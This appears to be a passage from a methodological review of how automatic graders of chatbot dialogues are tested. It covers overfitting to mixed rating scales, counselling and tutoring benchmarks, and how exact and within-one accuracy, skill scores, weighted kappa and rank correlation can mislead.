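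The two trained graders did extremely well in validation on relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity, but almost all of that performance disappeared in the test. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and inconsistent scores. The development scores suggest a more specific cause. All four dimensions were nominally scored from 0 to 100, but most of the scores lie between 6 and 10, with the rest spread up to 100. One batch of raters probably used a ten-point scale and another a hundred-point scale. A grader could then predict much of the ranking by recognising which batch a dialogue came from, perhaps from the style of the older chatbots.

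This shortcut could explain the results. If the two batches are equally large, a grader that separates them perfectly but orders the dialogues within each batch at random has a rank correlation of 0.75. The other six dimensions have no such mixture, and the trained graders never exceeded 0.49 on them in validation. In the test, everyone used the same scale for a given dimension, so recognising the batch no longer helped.

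The organisers, Mendonça and colleagues, suggest another probable cause for the fall in correlations. They found that all the automatic graders favoured Mistral, one of the six test chatbots, while people ranked it much lower. This may well have contributed, but one misjudged chatbot should affect every dimension, and the regression grader's large losses were confined to the four dimensions with mixed scales.

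The organisers averaged the correlations without their signs because some entrants might have reversed a scale, but this rewards a grader for ranking dialogues backwards. The classifier's −0.28 for relevance counts as much as 0.28 would. With the signs kept, the regression grader averages 0.13 in the test, the baseline 0.12, the prompted entry 0.06 and the classifier 0.01. The small trained grader was therefore level with a prompted model about 20 times its size, though neither was good. With 120 dialogues, chance alone can move a single correlation by about 0.18 in either direction.

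### When the test uses a different scale

Between development and test, the range for trust, skill, talent and capability changed from 0–5 to 1–5. Empathy went from 1–12 to 1–10, overall quality from 0–100 to 1–5, and the other four dimensions from 0–100 to 1–10.

Rank correlation still works after such a change because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose people give four dialogues 4, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a grader trained on the old scale gives them 38, 61, 74 and 90. The rank correlation is 1, but exact and within-one accuracy are both 0%. If the developer divides the grader's scores by ten and rounds them, both accuracies become 100%, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

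The formula above converts a 0–5 scale to a 1–5 scale by multiplying by 0.8 and adding 1. A 2 becomes 2.6 and a 3 becomes 3.4, so both round to 3 and the difference between them is lost. Elizabeth and colleagues' charts also show no 4s in the development scores for trust, skill, talent or capability. The numbers may have been codes for five possible answers, in which case no linear formula would convert them properly. It is safer to have people rate a few dozen dialogues on the new scale, fit the conversion to those ratings, and keep those dialogues out of the final test.

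Rank correlation can also be badly wrong if the test mixes two scales, as seems to have happened in the development data.

### Counselling over several sessions

A change of domain can be harder to correct than a change of scale. Li and colleagues' judge of spoken conversation lost five or six points of exact accuracy on recordings from other sources. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and prompted judges on cognitive behavioural therapy spread over six sessions.

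The 118 cases came from textbooks, other public sources and a synthetic dataset. At nearly 14,000 points in these cases, a model read summaries of the earlier sessions and of the current one, plus the latest turns. It then had to prefer the counsellor's original reply to a worse one. Language models wrote the worse replies, following instructions to give each one a subtle fault that therapy clients complain about, such as not listening. In a harder version, the model had to prefer the original to four worse replies at once.

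| Model | One worse reply | Four worse replies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 86% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, prompted | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 84% | 63% |
| Lowest of 16 models | 65% | 40% |

Three licensed practitioners each judged the same 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. So the best reward model was about as accurate as the least accurate practitioner, which is respectable for a model with 8 billion parameters.

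Most of the drop in scores on the harder version is arithmetic, since a model that must win four comparisons has four chances to fail. If the Llama model's errors were independent, its 86% would fall to about 56%, but it reached 67%. Zhou and colleagues instead read the lower scores as a sign that comparing pairs overstates a model's ability. Later sessions were not clearly harder. The Llama model's average over the two versions rose from 76% in early sessions to 81% in late ones, perhaps because the summaries left it with much less to remember.

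A reward model could also raise its score on the benchmark by recognising who wrote a reply, because the good replies come from the original cases and the bad ones from ten language models. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of very unusual length, but other differences in style may remain. A fairer test would include good replies by the same ten models.

### A grader tested on another model's labels

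Some developers train a grader on labels from a larger model instead of human ratings, then test it against more labels from that same model. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a maths tutor. They used Gemini-3-Pro to score tutoring dialogues on eight dimensions, including accuracy, emotional support and whether the tutor gave the answer away too early, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 803,000 of these annotations. On held-out dialogues, the grader agreed with Gemini's labels 88.4% of the time, and agreement ranged from 79% to 97% across the dimensions.

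This shows that the grader copies Gemini well. How well it would match teachers depends on how well Gemini matches them. If Gemini gave the teachers' score on 70% of dialogues, a grader that matched Gemini on 88% could match the teachers on anything from 58%, if every disagreement with Gemini was a new mistake, to 82%, if every disagreement corrected one of Gemini's mistakes.

Chang and colleagues therefore also had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of dialogues. The grader chose the same dialogue as the teachers in 82.0% of pairs, against 54.7% for Qwen3-32B without the training and 78.3% for GPT-5.1. So the grader learned much of what teachers value from Gemini's labels. It beat GPT-5.1 by only 11 pairs overall, and by only one pair among the 75 or so closest pairs. The 82.0% can't be compared directly with the 88.4%, because choosing between two dialogues is a different task from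 scoring one.

The grader then served as the reward model for the tutor. Training changes the tutor in whatever ways the grader rewards, including ways that teachers would not. The grader gave the finished tutor an average of 92.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.1 an average of 91.8. But teachers who compared the two without knowing which was which preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of pairs and the new tutor in 38%. The tutor had still improved, since teachers preferred it to its base model in 64% of pairs. The grader's agreement with Gemini's labels did not reveal that it would rank the new tutor and GPT-5.1 in the opposite order from teachers.

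### A procedure for testing a grader

Developers who want a grader to score future chatbots should test it on chatbots whose dialogues were all kept out of training and tuning. With 14 chatbots, they can form seven pairs and train seven graders, each using five pairs for training, one for tuning and one for testing. The test pair changes each time, so every chatbot is tested once. Close relatives, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, should stay in the same group. This takes more computing than a single split, but a single split with three test chatbots might happen to include only ones that are easy to score, or only hard ones.

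Tuning includes every choice that depends on results, such as the prompt, the rounding rule and when to stop training. The tuning set needs to be separate because some useless options will look good by chance if enough are tried. Elizabeth and colleagues chose among many prompting set-ups using about 60 dialogues per dimension. With so few dialogues, a set-up with no skill can easily show a correlation of 0.2. The challenge's organisers limited each team to five submissions on the test set for a similar reason.

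The results also need intervals, and these should come from resampling dialogues. Suppose a grader scores 200 test dialogues on seven dimensions and gets 70% of the 1,400 scores exactly right. If all 1,400 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.4 points either way. But a grader that misunderstands a conversation will probably get several of its scores wrong together. If right and wrong answers within a dialogue have a correlation of ρ, and there are m scores per dialogue, the interval widens by a factor of

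√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 and seven scores, the margin becomes 4.0 points. If the seven scores were always right or wrong together, it would be 6.4.

Developers can calculate a 95% interval for accuracy without knowing ρ. They draw 200 dialogues at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping each dialogue's seven scores together, and calculate the accuracy. They repeat the draw and the calculation a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two graders, they should calculate the difference in accuracy on each draw, so that both are tested on the same dialogues. For an interval that applies to future chatbots, they also need to draw the chatbots at random, and then dialogues within each. This interval will be wider, and it will be rough if the test has only a few chatbots.

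Finally, developers should list the results for each dimension and each human score. A grader for support conversations might be right on 70% of dialogues overall and still miss most of those that people gave the lowest score, which are often the ones a developer most needs to find. The test may include only a few of these. If there are ten and the grader is right on six, the 95% interval for its accuracy on them runs from about 31% to 83%. Having people rate more bad conversations would narrow that range.

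## What within-one accuracy rewards and how high guessing scores

Within-one accuracy counts a grader's score as correct if it is within one point of the human score. There are good reasons for this tolerance, but on a five-point scale it accepts two or three of the five possible scores, so a grader can do well without having learned much.

### The case for tolerance

People find neighbouring levels hard to tell apart. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015), a paper on combining crowd workers' labels, calls this "adjacency confusability" and gives the example of radiologists reading mammograms. A radiologist may rate a possible malignancy as a malignancy, but is less likely to rate an image with no cancer that way. If the raters can't reliably separate two levels, it makes little sense to expect a grader to.

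A one-point disagreement can be more informative than a match. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that essay quality varies continuously, although readers have to give whole numbers. If an essay's true score is 3.4, two competent readers might give it a 3 and a 4. Their average of 3.5 is closer to the true score than if both had given it a 3.

Exact accuracy also treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by four. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) gives an example of two systems that label texts as negative, neutral or positive. Both have an exact accuracy of 70%, even though one makes worse mistakes because it confuses negative with positive more often.

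*Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) uses accuracy@k, the share of predictions within k levels of the label. Accuracy@0 is exact accuracy and accuracy@1 is within-one accuracy. The paper describes accuracy@1 as often more informative for ordered levels, and treats the difference between the two as the share of near misses.

### Why the end scores never help

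On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of 1 is within one point of the label if the label is 1 or 2, and an answer of 2 is within one point if the label is 1, 2 or 3. By this measure, 2 is always at least as good an answer as 1, and likewise 4 is always at least as good as 5. A developer could therefore replace every 1 from a grader with a 2 and every 5 with a 4 without lowering the grader's within-one accuracy.

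Suppose people gave 5% of the test dialogues a 1, 10% a 2, 30% a 3, 40% a 4 and 15% a 5. The three graders below all have perfect within-one accuracy.

| Grader | Exact | Within one |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the human score | 100% | 100% |
| Gives the human score, but with 2 for 1 and 4 for 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Gives 2 if the human score is 1 or 2, and 4 otherwise | 50% | 100% |

The third grader uses just two scores. It has learned only to separate poor dialogues from the rest, yet it gets the same within-one accuracy as a grader that is always right.

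High within-one accuracy is even easier to reach on shorter scales. On a three-level scale, the middle answer is never more than one level off. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which used within-one accuracy for tweets labelled negative, neutral or positive, points out that labelling every tweet neutral gives a perfect score. In the earlier example of two systems with 70% exact accuracy, 60% of the texts were neutral. A system that always answered "neutral" would have only 60% exact accuracy but 100% within-one accuracy, higher than that of the system that more often confuses negative with positive.

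On a four-level scale, an answer of 2 is off by more than one point only if the label is 4, and an answer of 3 only if the label is 1. Perelman reviewed a comparison of nine essay-scoring programs with human readers, in which many of the scales were this short. The share of scores within one point was often 0.99 for both people and programs, so he left that measure out of his summary tables. Exact agreement still separated the programs, ranging from 0.47 for the worst to 0.72 for the best on one set of essays scored on four levels.

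### The best answer under each measure

Some graders output a probability for each score, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which score to report. Suppose a grader gives one dialogue a 40% chance of a 1, 5% of a 2, 15% of a 3, 20% of a 4 and 20% of a 5. This could happen if the chatbot was blunt and the grader has learned that raters tend to either hate or like bluntness. The table shows the expected result of reporting each score, assuming the probabilities are right.

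| Answer | Exact | Within one | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **40%** | 45% | 1.75 | 5.65 |
| 2 | 5% | **60%** | 1.55 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 15% | 40% | **1.45** | **2.65** |
| 4 | 20% | 55% | 1.65 | 4.15 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 2.25 | 7.65 |

The best answer for exact accuracy is the most likely score, which is 1. The best answer for within-one accuracy is the middle of the three neighbouring scores with the highest total probability. That is 2, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a combined probability of 60%, even though 2 is itself the least likely score, at 5%.

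For absolute error, the best answer is the median. The probability of a 1 or a 2 is 45% and adding the 3 brings it to 60%, so the median is 3. For squared error, it is the mean:

0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.75

If the grader can report fractions, an answer of 2.75 gives an average squared error of 2.59, slightly better than the 2.65 for an answer of 3. An answer of 3 is best for absolute error but tied for worst on within-one accuracy.

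The measures usually agree when the probabilities have a single peak near the middle of the scale. In the earlier example of ordered cut-points, the probabilities were about 3%, 15%, 44%, 30% and 8%, and 3 is the best whole-number answer under all four measures.

Near the ends of the scale, the best answer for exact accuracy can differ from the best answer for within-one accuracy, even when the grader is fairly sure. Suppose it gives a dialogue a 70% chance of a 1, 20% of a 2 and 10% of a 3. The best answer for both exact accuracy and absolute error is 1. But a 1 has only a 90% chance of being within one point, while a 2 is certain to be. A developer who chooses answers to maximise within-one accuracy would therefore report a 2 for a dialogue that most likely deserves a 1.

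A developer can therefore raise a grader's within-one accuracy without further training, by changing the rule that turns probabilities into scores. To interpret a reported within-one accuracy, readers need to know which rule the developer used.

### How high guessing scores

The simplest guesser picks one of K scores at random, with every score equally likely. Suppose the human labels are also spread evenly. There are then K × K equally likely pairs of guess and label. In K of them the two are equal, and in 2(K − 1) they are neighbours. The chance of coming within one point is

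(K + 2(K − 1)) / K² = (3K − 2) / K²

Always giving the same score from the middle of the scale does better. That score is within one point of three of the K levels, so this strategy succeeds 3/K of the time.

| Levels | Exact, either guess | Within one, random guess | Within one, constant middle guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 7 | 14% | 39% | 43% |
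| 10 | 10% | 28% | 30% |

Human labels are rarely spread so evenly, which is why random scores came within one point on 54% to 57% of the GMAT essays rather than the 39% the table gives for seven levels.

One can calculate the expected agreement between two unrelated sets of scores by multiplying each score's probability in one set by its probability in the other, then adding the products. *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Winsteps, gives an example with three levels. Rater A has a 10% chance of giving a 1, 40% of a 2 and 50% of a 3, and rater B has chances of 20%, 60% and 20%. If they rate independently, both give a 1 in 2% of cases, a 2 in 24% and a 3 in 10%, so they match 36% of the time. They differ by more than one point only when one gives a 1 and the other a 3. From the same probabilities, this happens in 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 12% of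 cases, so they would come within one point 88% of the time.

For the five-point labels used earlier (5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 15%), random scores drawn in the same proportions would match 28.5% of the time and come within one point 71.5% of the time. Always answering 4 does better on both measures, matching 40% of the time and coming within one point 85% of the time (30% + 40% + 15%).

Guessing the same score every time on a five-point scale can reach at least 50% within-one accuracy, however people scored the dialogues. A guess of 2 counts as correct for labels 1 to 3, and a guess of 4 for labels 3 to 5. These ranges cover every label, so one of the two guesses must be correct at least half the time.

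A constant guess scores high on the data in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Chang and colleagues tested four prompted models on 253 replies by Japanese companies to investors' questions. The replies are labelled from −2 for a strong refusal to +2 for a strong commitment, and the five labels occur 2, 11, 72, 139 and 29 times, from lowest to highest. Always answering +1 is exactly right on 139 replies (55%) and within one point on 240 (95%). Chang and colleagues report the within-one figure as 91%, which does not match their own counts.

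The researchers decided before ranking the models to use only measures on which the constant guess left at least 15 percentage points of room for improvement. Within-one accuracy failed this test, and by the corrected figure the constant guess leaves only five points. Over 15 combinations of instructions and settings, Qwen3-235B came last of the four models on the measures they kept, but on within-one accuracy alone, two of their three ranking methods put it second.

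Readers can easily overrate an agreement figure reported without a guessing level. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a language-model judge with the average of 16 experts on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge came within one point of the experts' average on 57.5% of items, which the paper calls acceptable agreement. A random whole-number guess would do so about 40% of the time, rather than the 52% in the table, because an average such as 4.6 has only two whole numbers within one point of it.

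A constant guess could do better. On one dimension, the experts' scores averaged 4.59, so at least 59% of the items must have averaged 4 or more. Always answering 5 would have come within one point on those items. The judge's scores on that dimension averaged 3.50, more than a point too low, but it ranked the items fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. Unlike rank correlation, within-one accuracy penalises a judge for being too strict.

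### Skill compared with a constant guess

Developers can correct for an easy test by calculating how much of the available improvement a grader achieves:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy of the best constant guess on the same measure. A skill of 1 means that the grader is always right, 0 means that it does no better than the constant guess, and a negative skill means that it does worse. If always answering 4 scores 85% within one, a grader that scores 90% has a skill of

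(0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33

The grader has therefore eliminated a third of the constant guess's misses. On a test where the constant guess scores 60%, a grader with 80% within-one accuracy has a skill of 0.50. Its accuracy is ten points lower than the other grader's, but it has eliminated a larger share of the constant guess's misses, half instead of a third.

The four models that Chang and colleagues tested had little skill on exact accuracy. The results with one standard set of instructions were as follows.

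| Model | Exact accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2% | −0.02 |

Exact accuracy on five levels was 54% to 62%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing. But only the Claude model clearly beat the constant guess, and even its lead is uncertain with 253 items. A model with a skill near zero may still have some use, because exact accuracy gives no credit for finding the few refusals, which the constant guess misses.

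Estimates of skill are less precise when the baseline is high. If a grader comes within one point on 90% of 200 test dialogues, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 86% to 94%. With the baseline fixed at 85%, the interval for its skill runs from 0.06 to 0.61, so the grader could be barely better than guessing or quite good. Choosing the constant score from a small test set also makes guessing look slightly better than it is, so it is better to choose it from the training labels.

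The skill of ESC-RANK, the grader for emotional-support conversations, is hard to determine because Zhao and colleagues report average scores for each chatbot but not how many dialogues received each score. The averages do set a minimum for how well a constant guess would score. In English, empathy scores averaged 2.80 on the scale from 0 to 4, so no more than 40% of dialogues could have received a 0 or a 1, even if all the others received a 4. Always answering 3 would therefore come within one point on at least about 60% of dialogues.

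The constant guess could also score far higher than that, because the average would be the same if nearly every dialogue had received a 2, 3 or 4. ESC-RANK came within one point of the human empathy score on 98.7% of English test dialogues. That is a skill of 0.97 if the constant guess scores 60%, but only 0.36 if it scores 98%. Publishing the number of dialogues at each level would let readers calculate the constant guess's actual score.

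### Reading the two figures together

Exact and within-one accuracy together divide a grader's scores into three groups. If exact accuracy is E and within-one accuracy is W, then W − E of the scores miss by exactly one point and 1 − W miss by two or more. The share of misses that are large is

(1 − W) / (1 − E)

The table applies this to ESC-RANK's average English results, to the judge of human-likeness in speech and to two guessers.

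| Grader | Exact | Within one | Off by one | Off by two or more | Share of misses that are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-RANK | 71.3% | 99.2% | 27.9% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Speech judge | 70.6% | 84.7% | 14.1% | 15.3% | 52% |
| Always 4, with the labels used earlier | 40% | 85% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| Random, with evenly spread labels | 20% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 60% |

ESC-RANK and the speech judge are almost equal in exact accuracy, but ESC-RANK makes large errors far less often. This doesn't prove that ESC-RANK is the better model, because the two were tested against different labels. For example, if most of the speech labels were near the two ends of the scale, a wrong score would more often be far off.

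Exact accuracy (E) and within-one accuracy (W) also bound the average error. On a five-level scale, a miss of more than one point is a miss of two, three or four, so the average error lies between (W − E) + 2(1 − W) and (W − E) + 4(1 − W). This gives 0.30 to 0.31 points for ESC-RANK and 0.45 to 0.75 for the speech judge.

A large difference between exact and within-one accuracy is a good sign if the grader also has few large misses and high skill, but it can also come from always answering near the middle of the human scores. The constant guess has a difference of 45 points, larger than that of either trained grader.

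Neither exact nor within-one accuracy shows whether a grader's errors are too high or too low. If a grader misses by one point on 30% of dialogues, half too high and half too low, its average score is correct. If all of those scores are too high, its average is 0.3 points too high.

This can matter a lot when developers use a grader to compare chatbots. The 14 chatbots in the English part of ESC-Eval had average overall scores between 1.34 and 1.90 out of 4, a range of only 0.56 points. ESC-RANK missed the overall score by exactly one point on 44% of English test dialogues. If those misses were spread evenly across chatbots and went equally in both directions, the averages would hardly change. But if the grader scored half of the worst chatbot's dialogues one point too high and a quarter of the best one's one point too low, the worst chatbot would rank above the best. None of these errors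 would lower the grader's within-one accuracy. Developers can check for this by comparing the grader's average score with the human average for each chatbot.

### One-point errors that cross a line

Some one-point errors change how a dialogue is handled. Suppose a company has staff review every dialogue that the grader scores 1 or 2. Of 1,000 dialogues with the labels used earlier, people would give 50 a 1 and 100 a 2. If the grader scores each of these 150 dialogues one point too high and the rest correctly, it has 85% exact accuracy and 100% within-one accuracy, but the staff review only 50 of the 150 poor dialogues.

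The labels for company replies have a similar line between 0 (no commitment) and +1 (weak commitment). In an example from Chang and colleagues, an investor asks a company about raising its dividend, and the company answers that it will "consider it positively". Taken literally, this is a weak commitment, but in Japanese it can also be a polite way of promising nothing.

The researchers had each model label the replies twice, once with instructions to read them literally and once with instructions to consider what such phrases usually imply. When the human label was +1, the models changed their answer in 27.5% of cases. Across all replies, every model's most common change was from +1 to 0. The two sets of instructions also differed in length and examples, so the way of reading may not be the only cause of the changes.

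If the human label is +1, within-one accuracy counts both 0 and +1 as correct, so it stays the same however often a model switches between them. There is a strong argument for this tolerance because the two scores are hard to tell apart, but an investor who wants to know whether the company has committed itself to anything needs the model to distinguish them.

One remedy is grouped accuracy, which Li and colleagues used for their speech judge. It merges levels with the same practical meaning, then requires an exact match. Li and colleagues merged 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, so predicting 1 when the human rating is 2 still counts as correct, but predicting 3 does not.

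Grouping the ratings also lowers the scores that guessing can get. With these three groups, random guesses on evenly spread labels are right 36% of the time, compared with 52% under within-one accuracy. For the labels used earlier, always answering 4 scores 55% instead of 85%. If the company replies are grouped into refusals, neutral answers and commitments, the constant guess scores 66% instead of 95%.

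Within-one accuracy accepts a 3 in place of a 2 or a 4, or the reverse, but the stricter grouped accuracy doesn't. These mismatches made up 0.6% of the speech judge's scores on the researchers' own data. On outside recordings, they made up 4.6% for the synthetic voices, 3.6% for the telephone calls and 2.9% for the clean recordings, so the judge disagreed with the experts more often there about whether there was any evidence either way.

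Grouped accuracy brings back sharp borders, so a grader loses credit for giving a 3 to a dialogue labeled 2, even if raters found it hard to choose between the two. It also doesn't fix uneven labels. If the company that reviews poor dialogues uses only two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, then always guessing 3–5, which sends nothing to the staff, is correct for 85% of dialogues. The company should also calculate the share of poor dialogues the grader finds, which would be 0% for that guess and 33% for the grader described above.

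Developers should base the groups on the rating guide and the intended use, and fix them before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever grouping makes the grader look best. A grouping that suits one scale may be wrong for another. For example, a developer who wants to catch harmful advice should not merge the two lowest levels of ESC-Eval's information scale, because only the lowest level covers harmful advice.

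## Weighted kappa, rank correlation and average error on the same data

The grader that scores best on exact and within-one accuracy may not score best on weighted kappa, rank correlation, average error or mean bias, and the best grader can also differ among these four measures.

### Three graders and 100 dialogues

Suppose people have scored 100 dialogues in the proportions used earlier: five got a 1, ten a 2, thirty a 3, forty a 4 and fifteen a 5. Grader A always answers 4. Grader C answers one point above the human score, up to the maximum of 5. Grader B sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low. The table shows how many times B gave each answer for each human score.

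| Human score | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 24 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 14 | 29 | 36 | 17 | 100 |

B matches the human score on 55 dialogues, misses by one point on 30 and misses by two on 15.

### Kappa as a choice of weights

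Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement they would show if they were unrelated:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

Here O_ij is the share of dialogues that people scored i and the grader scored j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, which is the share that people scored i multiplied by the share that the grader scored j. The weight w_ij is the penalty for scoring a dialogue j when people scored it i, and the sums run over all pairs of scores. Kappa is 1 if the total penalty is zero, 0 if it equals the penalty expected by chance, and negative if it is larger than that.

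The developer chooses the weights. The table gives the penalty for a miss of each size under four choices.

| Version of kappa | Exact match | One point | Two points | Three points | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Within-one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

The unweighted version is exact accuracy corrected for chance. The within-one version applies the same correction to within-one accuracy, although papers that report the one-point tolerance rarely include it. For grader B, the chance that two unrelated scores would be at least two points apart is

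0.05 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.53 + 0.30 × 0.21 + 0.40 × 0.18 + 0.15 × 0.47 = 0.30

The first term is the share of dialogues that people gave a 1, multiplied by the share that B gave a 3, 4 or 5. If B's scores were unrelated to the human ratings, they would be within one point of them 70% of the time. They are within one point 85% of the time, so B's within-one kappa is 1 − 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50.

B and the constant guess both reach 85% within-one accuracy. B's kappa is still above zero because kappa compares B with random scores in the same proportions as B's, and those are easier to beat than the best constant guess.

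### How the three graders compare

Mean bias, in the last row of the table, is the grader's average score minus the human average, which is 3.50.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| Within-one accuracy | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Average error | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Within-one kappa | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
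| Quadratic kappa | 0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Mean bias | +0.50 | −0.02 | +0.85 |

B is best on exact accuracy, average error and bias, and C is best on within-one accuracy, quadratic kappa and rank correlation. C gives the wrong score to 85 dialogues, but a developer can easily correct for this by subtracting one point from each of its scores, which brings its exact accuracy to 85% and its quadratic kappa to 0.92. Adding or subtracting a constant would not fix B, because its scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

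Within-one accuracy can't separate A from B, although A has learned nothing about individual dialogues. Correcting it for chance separates them but still gives C a perfect result, because one-point errors carry no penalty. Average error puts A slightly ahead of C, because A always gives the median human score.

Linear and quadratic kappa rank B and C differently because of B's 15 two-point misses. With linear weights, B's misses add up to 60 and C's to 85. With quadratic weights, each two-point miss counts as 4, so B's total rises to 90 while C's stays at 85. Whether a two-point miss is four times as bad as a one-point miss depends on the rating guide.

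C's rank correlation is below 1 only because C gives a 5 to dialogues that people rated 4 as well as to those they rated 5. A's correlation is undefined because A gives every dialogue the same score and so doesn't rank them. Some software returns an error or a blank for an undefined correlation, and a developer who averages correlations over several dimensions should count it as zero rather than leave it out.

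Mean bias reveals C's problem, but it can be close to zero for a poor grader. B's is −0.02 although B is wrong on 45 dialogues, because its overly high and overly low scores cancel out. According to *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), standards in essay scoring call for reporting quadratic kappa, exact agreement and a standardized mean difference, which is the bias in units of standard deviation. C's bias is 0.83 standard deviations of the human scores.

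### Quadratic kappa and correlation

Quadratic kappa can also be written in terms of averages and spreads:

κ = 2 s_HG / (s_H² + s_G² + (m_H − m_G)²)

Here m_H and m_G are the average human and grader scores, s_H² and s_G² are their variances, and s_HG is their covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together. For C this gives 2 × 0.825 / (1.05 + 0.7275 + 0.7225) = 0.66. The last term in the denominator is the square of C's bias. Without it, kappa would be 0.93, close to C's Pearson correlation of 0.94.

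When the Pearson correlation is positive, quadratic kappa on the same data is never higher. B's scores have nearly the same average and spread as the human scores, so its kappa and correlation are both 0.58.

In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of coefficient matters in practice. They simulated pairs of raters who each scored 200 items on five levels, with 10,000 runs in each of eight conditions. They counted two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion if their values differed by no more than 0.10. Quadratic kappa and Pearson's correlation always led to the same conclusion when the raters had equal averages. When one rater's average was about half a standard deviation higher and agreement was otherwise strong, the two coefficients led to the same conclusion in 92% to 96% of runs.

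The results were similar for real ratings. Seven pathologists had classified 118 biopsies on five levels, and quadratic kappa and Pearson correlation were within 0.10 of each other for 15 of the 21 pairs of pathologists. The same was true for 27 of 31 pairs of ratings of teachers. The pairs of pathologists with larger gaps between the two coefficients tended to have different average ratings. For example, one pathologist averaged 2.65 and another 1.76, and their quadratic kappa was 0.40 while their Pearson correlation was 0.57. Linear kappa was usually much lower than either coefficient, so a linear kappa from one paper shouldn't be compared with a quadratic kappa from another.

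De Raadt and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation when the size of a disagreement matters, partly because critics regard the weights in kappa as arbitrary. This is reasonable for raters who share training and a scale. But C is much further off than the raters in their simulations, and for a grader like that, correlation differs widely from kappa. A developer who prefers a correlation should publish the mean bias with it.

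### Criticisms of quadratic kappa

Quadratic kappa has been the standard measure in essay scoring for over two decades, and critics have objected to it for much of that time. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses it as the main measure of its own graders but lists its faults: its value depends on the scale and on how common each score is, and its squared penalty need not match what the levels in a rating guide mean.

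Yannakoudakis and Cummins tested how quadratic weighted kappa depends on the distribution of scores. They simulated 5,000 human scores on a five-point scale, then created a grader by moving a random quarter of them by two points. Exact accuracy was always 75% and the average error always 0.5, yet kappa changed with the spread of the human scores. Kappa is 1 minus the observed quadratic penalty divided by the penalty expected by chance. The observed penalty is always 0.25 × 4 = 1, so kappa is 0.75 when the scores are spread widely enough to give an expected penalty of 4, but 0.50 when the expected penalty is 2.

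Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, but the behaviour is partly justified. If nearly all dialogues deserve a 3 or a 4, a grader that often misses by two points can't tell them apart, whereas the same errors disturb the ranking less when scores run from 1 to 5.

Another of their examples is weaker evidence against kappa than they suggest. Two programs mark the same 100 essays as pass or fail, and people passed 80 of them. One program agrees with people on 40 essays and has a kappa of 0.12. The other agrees on 65 and has a kappa of 0. Yannakoudakis and Cummins object that the second program has the higher agreement and also passes a share of essays closer to the human one. But it passes 75% of the essays that people passed and 75% of those that people failed, so its marks don't help separate good essays from bad ones. The first program is far too strict, but people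 also passed every essay it passes, so it should have the higher kappa if the aim is to tell essays apart.

The range of the scale also matters. When Yannakoudakis and Cummins merged neighbouring marks on examination scripts marked from 1 to 40 until three levels were left, quadratic kappa fell more than the other measures they tried. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.721 on each of two sets of school essays, but exact agreement is 65% on the set scored from 2 to 12 and 29% on the set scored from 2 to 24.

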